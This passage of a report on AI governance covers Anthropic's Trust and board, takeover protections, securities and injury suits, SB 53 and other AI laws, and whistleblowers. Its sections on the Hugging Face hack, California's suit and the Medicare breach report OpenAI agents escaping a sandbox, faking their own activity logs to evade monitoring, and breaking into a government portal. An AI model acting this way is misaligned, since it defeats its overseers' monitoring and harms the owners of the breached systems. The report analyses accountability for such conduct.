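Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the board can overrule them. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust appears to have elected both. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's committee is part of the company itself.

If the managers wanted to release a model and the trustees wanted to wait, the trustees would usually have to work through the board. According to Popular AI, Anthropic says in the S-1 that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with their directors have to go to the trouble of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

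The trustees would also need to hear about the dispute, agree among themselves and find new directors before the release date, which might be only days away. The Trust left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months. It might fill a seat much faster in an emergency, but if it missed the release date, withdrawing the model would be much harder than delaying it.

The trustees can directly veto only Risk Reports that rely heavily on the argument from marginal risk. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the safety policy, so four directors could remove this veto before the trustees used it.

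Stockholders have even less influence over a delay. They don't vote on products, so they can't overrule Amodei and most of the board if they want to wait. Outside investors also can't elect a director without the founders' support, and Anthropic warned them that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission.

### Selling the company

Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs approval from the board and then from stockholders with a majority of the votes. With 50.1% of the votes, the founders can reject any buyer. They can also approve one over the objections of all other stockholders, unless the law gives a particular class its own vote.

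The Trust has less control over a sale. Under the certificate that loops examined, Anthropic had to tell the Trust before a majority of its shares changed hands or it transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to vote against the deal. If the founders wanted to sell and the Trust's three freely chosen directors did not, the seventh director would decide. With that seat empty, the directors would split three to three. Before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

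A buyer the founders disliked would have very little chance of taking control. It could offer to buy shares directly from the public, but even all the Class A shares would give it only 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the Trust's directors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult. The buyer's best hope would be a disagreement among the founders, because a deadlock would leave the decision to the holders of Class A shares.

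### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Some critics of the Trust worry that such a body could have too much power. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission while Unilever ran the finances and operations. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory. Several American states sold investments in Unilever in protest. A year later Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee that would keep selling there, and the independent board sued. The two sides settled, but the board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing it over Gaza.

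The legal scholars Fried and Reiter see a "Ben & Jerry's risk" in AI companies. A mission guardian, a body given power over a company to protect its purpose, can cost the owners a great deal of money without losing any itself. Fortune (2026) reported in June that in their paper they prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement if the Trust went too far. They do not credit Anthropic with removing the conflict between mission and profit.

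The founders' 50.1% vote weakens that argument, because outside investors can't get rid of a reckless Trust unless the founders agree. The seven founders do have a strong reason to protect the company's value, since each owns about $20 billion in shares. They have promised to give most of that wealth away, but a fall in the share price would also shrink their gifts. Investors may therefore still have some protection, but it depends on the founders, whom they cannot replace.

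For the public, the greater danger is that the Trust will be too weak. Ben & Jerry's independent board had written rights and used them openly, but Unilever controlled the operations, so it was able to sell the Israeli business over the board's objections. The Trust is in a stronger position because the directors it elects vote on everything the company does, including who runs it. But the Trust would be trying to restrain founders who manage Anthropic and also control the general vote.

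### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" to describe how companies with scruples can end up with owners who have none. Suppose a developer's shares are worth $100 each while it holds back dangerous models, and a buyer who plans to release them offers $110. An investor with 100 shares might willingly give up the extra $1,000 to keep the models off the market. But such a small holding will hardly ever decide the outcome, so the investor may as well sell. If most investors reason this way, the buyer gets the company even though most investors would have preferred to stop the sale.

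*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's share classes now prevent the takeover in this example, because a buyer who persuaded every public investor to sell would still not control the company.

A company can also drift from its mission while its owners stay the same. Anthropic's founders still need customers, computing capacity and staff whose pay depends partly on the share price, and competitors' releases affect all three. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if competitors did not, months before it had any public stockholders and without a change of control. Takeover protection would not have prevented that decision, because the company's own leaders made it.

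### Do the trustees know enough about AI safety?

The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Stein-Perlman complained that the Trust's two AI safety experts had left and nobody with the same expertise had replaced them. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the Trust in August 2026, found only three trustees in office. He thought they might represent foreign policy and economic disruption well, but loss of control over AI less well.

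Four of the five seats were filled by late October, according to Lichtenberg:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the government on national security.

Turnover has been high for such a small group. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined as a trustee, but Kingston's list of trustees seven months later did not include him.

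One reply is that trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models. Someone who has supervised banks or assessed security threats may be good at recognising a director who will stand up to a confident chief executive. Trustees can also ask Anthropic for information and resources. They needn't be researchers to take the danger seriously, and Kingston notes that Bernanke endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

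This reply works better for elections than for the Trust's other duties. Trustees who approve a Risk Report must decide whether a technical argument about competitors' models is sound, and without expertise they will depend on the company's explanation. The directors on the safety and risk committee don't come from AI research either, though Narasimhan's experience of drug trials, where a company must prove that a product is safe before selling it, could be useful. At least one trustee with a record in alignment research would help the others know what to ask. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the Trust still looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety.

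### What the Trust is known to have done

Neither the Trust nor any director it elected is publicly known to have changed a decision about a model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos and postponed training in 2026, but it has not said that the trustees or their directors asked for either. The Trust's visible work is choosing trustees and directors.

The Trust came closest to being tested in February, when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's rules required the board to consult the Trust, so the trustees must have had a chance to object. Either they accepted the change or their objections failed to stop it. The Trust had not yet elected a majority of the directors, and it has not explained its view.

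The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the Trust does nothing. The public learned of the OpenAI committee's two requests for delay only because its chair testified in Musk's lawsuit, and no trial has forced Anthropic's trustees to describe their work. Directors may also have changed managers' minds in private, or managers may have dropped plans that they expected the directors to reject.

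Outsiders could judge the Trust more easily if they could read the contracts that govern it. In October, loops urged Anthropic to publish two of them, the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement to which the Trust appeared to be a party. The voting agreement could matter as much as the trust agreement, because such agreements can commit a stockholder to electing particular people.

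## Who outside the company can enforce its promises

If a developer's own directors let it break a safety promise, only outsiders can hold it to account. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a three-part test of accountability from political theory: outsiders must be able to see what the company did, they must be able to make it justify itself to a competent body, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost found that the US regulator of medical devices meets all three conditions, partly because it can take a product off the market. No American regulator has that power over frontier models, so outsiders have to rely on other laws, voluntary pledges and employees who speak up.

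### Securities suits

Shareholders can sue a company for fraud if it made a false or misleading statement about something important, its executives knew or recklessly ignored the truth, and the shareholders lost money as a result. Investors in private companies can sue too, but it is much easier if the company is listed on a stock exchange. Courts usually presume that a listed company's share price reflects its public statements, so thousands of investors can sue together without each proving that they read the false statement.

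A stricter rule applies to the S-1. Investors who bought shares in the offering can recover losses caused by an important false statement in it, even if the mistake was honest. They can claim only for a fall below the offering price. Anthropic's public offering was for about 1.13 billion shares at $83 each. If a false statement about safety testing came to light and the price fell to $63, buyers could claim up to $20 a share, or about $22.5 billion. At the 30 November price of $106.45, the shares would have to lose 22% before anyone had a claim under this rule.

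Investors filed at least 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, according to Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026). None of the cases it describes concerns a frontier developer's safety promises. The closest is against Evolv Technologies, which agreed to pay $15 million after investors accused it of overstating how well its AI scanners detect weapons. Securities settlements of any kind averaged $56.4 million in that half-year, about what Anthropic earned every seven hours in the third quarter. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also act, but it has stepped back from cases about exaggerated AI claims.

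These rules give companies a reason to make vague promises, because judges often dismiss suits over general optimism, which they call "puffery". If a company says it tests every model for six weeks and a model gets only four, investors can prove the statement false. A statement that the company takes testing seriously is much harder to disprove.

The rules also encourage companies to warn investors about risks, because investors can't easily claim that a company hid a danger it described. Anthropic devoted 93 of its S-1's 335 pages to risks, whereas SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Given that warning, a bad decision to release a model would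 not by itself make the prospectus false.

A risk warning doesn't protect a company if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because it had warned about security risks in general terms without disclosing a flaw it had already found. This gives publicly traded developers a good reason to disclose serious incidents.

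In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing describes harm to the public only as a risk to Anthropic. For example, it mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions their loss of skills. He suggests that the company publish a second document about the risks to everyone else. His criticism is accurate, but it applies more to the law than to Anthropic, because a prospectus exists to inform investors. The length of the risk section is a poor measure of its candour, since Mowshowitz found that the section mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger.

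Risk warnings that protect a company from lawsuits by its investors can help other plaintiffs sue it. Four non-profits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company to block their development of AI models, citing executives' warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the danger, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Its lawyers therefore have reason to want strong warnings in the prospectus and milder ones elsewhere.

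### Laws that make safety policies enforceable

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they follow their framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

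New York's RAISE Act follows a similar plan, and the European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers above similar thresholds | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
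| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the EU's code of practice sets at 2 to 15 days |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
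| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum fine at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In Europe, a fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but it gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so there is hardly any record of how it uses them.

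SB 53 now requires a developer to publish its test results no later than the day it releases a model, so Google and xAI probably could not release models without a model card again, as they did in 2025. Large developers must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, including models that are never released to the public.

Under SB 53, the developer still writes the framework it has to follow, and can change it at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise to "consider" pausing is almost impossible to break, so the law gives companies another reason to be vague. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so breaking the better-known policy might not break the law.

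As far as is publicly known, the state has not fined anyone under SB 53. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework, according to Fortune (2026). In August the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

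#### Why the Hugging Face hack didn't count

A state official told legislators in August that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

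The exclusion may be narrower than that. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law exempts deception only during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, but the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. A court could decide that OpenAI had to report this, but nobody is known to have asked a court to rule on it.

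Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, wider incident reporting and mandatory outside evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That month he also signed two laws on AI auditors. The laws don't require developers to hire an auditor, but an audit can reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. They also bar auditors whose financial interests would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, though auditors still face pressure because their clients pay them.

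### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who also has powers over OpenAI's restructuring, used older and broader laws when he sued the company and its Foundation on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices and letting agents enter other people's systems. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance because it endangers a considerable number of people and the danger outweighs the benefit.

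Bonta cites more than 80 cases, reported to him by OpenAI, in which the company lost control of agents during testing. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 80 violations by two defendants would cost $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each person misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and change how it tests models. A court order to change testing would matter much more than the fine, because a judge could punish OpenAI for disobeying it.

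OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the claims. Nuisance suits can lead to large settlements, and in 2019 three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a Californian case about lead. But that case was about a known poison in many homes, whereas much of Bonta's suit is about harm that might happen later.

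Bonta's investigation also shows how much enforcement depends on information from the company. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, but says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. It commits the companies to "robust internal controls", and the White House described it as a statement of principles (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Trump called it a voluntary agreement to "self-police" (CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*).

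Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls, which will determine what the auditors should check, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline faces no fine, and nobody can sue it merely for breaking its word. The government could still put pressure on it, for instance by buying from its competitors. The pledge is also specific enough for outsiders to check. Investors could sue a listed company that told them an independent auditor had approved its controls when no such audit had taken place. The reporter Moran notes that OpenAI has been the only one of the six without publicly traded shares since SpaceX listed in June. But state consumer laws like the one Bonta is using cover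 private companies too.

### Injury suits and insurance

A person harmed by an AI model can sue its developer, but usually has to show that the developer was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly discussing his plans with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The estate of Suzanne Adams also sued that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast* listed both cases as unresolved at the end of 2025. At least eight states have since sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

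The Adams case matters because she was a bystander, and a win for her estate would make developers pay for more of the harm to outsiders. But injury suits can be brought only after harm has happened, so a near miss gives nobody a claim. Injury suits would also work badly for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

Insurers can sometimes enforce promises before an accident. An insurer might require certain tests before it covers a model, and refuse to pay if the company lied about running them. But according to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers that won't cover such an incident have no reason to inspect a company's precautions against it.

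### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a broken promise long before a regulator does. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's equity. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from most of these promises. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, had refused to sign even though he expected it to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would do that, so the threat could keep staff quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

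SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. An employee who sues has to show that reporting contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports it receives with their directors every quarter.

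SB 53's whistleblower protection has two large gaps. First, it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on a product team who noticed a problem might not qualify. General California law protects other employees who report illegal acts, but a dangerous release may be legal. Second, SB 53 protects reports to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but not to journalists.

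Some employees resign to speak publicly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

A resignation has no legal force, and someone who leaves can no longer see what the company is doing. But Coxon's resignation seems to have influenced politicians. Newsom issued his order on AI safety later that month, when the public was alarmed by both the resignation and the recent hacks. It is hard to say how much either contributed. Anthropic's listing may make such departures easier, because employees who can sell their shares have less financial need to stay.

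### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The information most likely came from OpenAI's own review of its models' behaviour, which it expanded after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI says it notified the organisations affected. It is unclear when OpenAI first knew about the Medicare breach. Either its monitoring missed the breach for about three months, until September, or OpenAI knew earlier and withheld the information from the government whose system was breached.

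None of the outside channels revealed the breach. OpenAI had no public shareholders to inform, and on the state's reading of SB 53 it probably had nothing to report, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The White House Accord didn't exist yet. No employee is known to have alerted the authorities. Data-breach laws usually require the owner of the data to report a theft, but owners can't report a theft they haven't noticed. Bonta's lawsuit cites intrusions into Australian government websites that June, but he filed it about two months after Australia's government found out.

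OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That definition would probably have covered the Medicare breach, but under SB 53 a report of it would have gone to California's emergency services office and stayed out of public records. State officials can pass such reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments.
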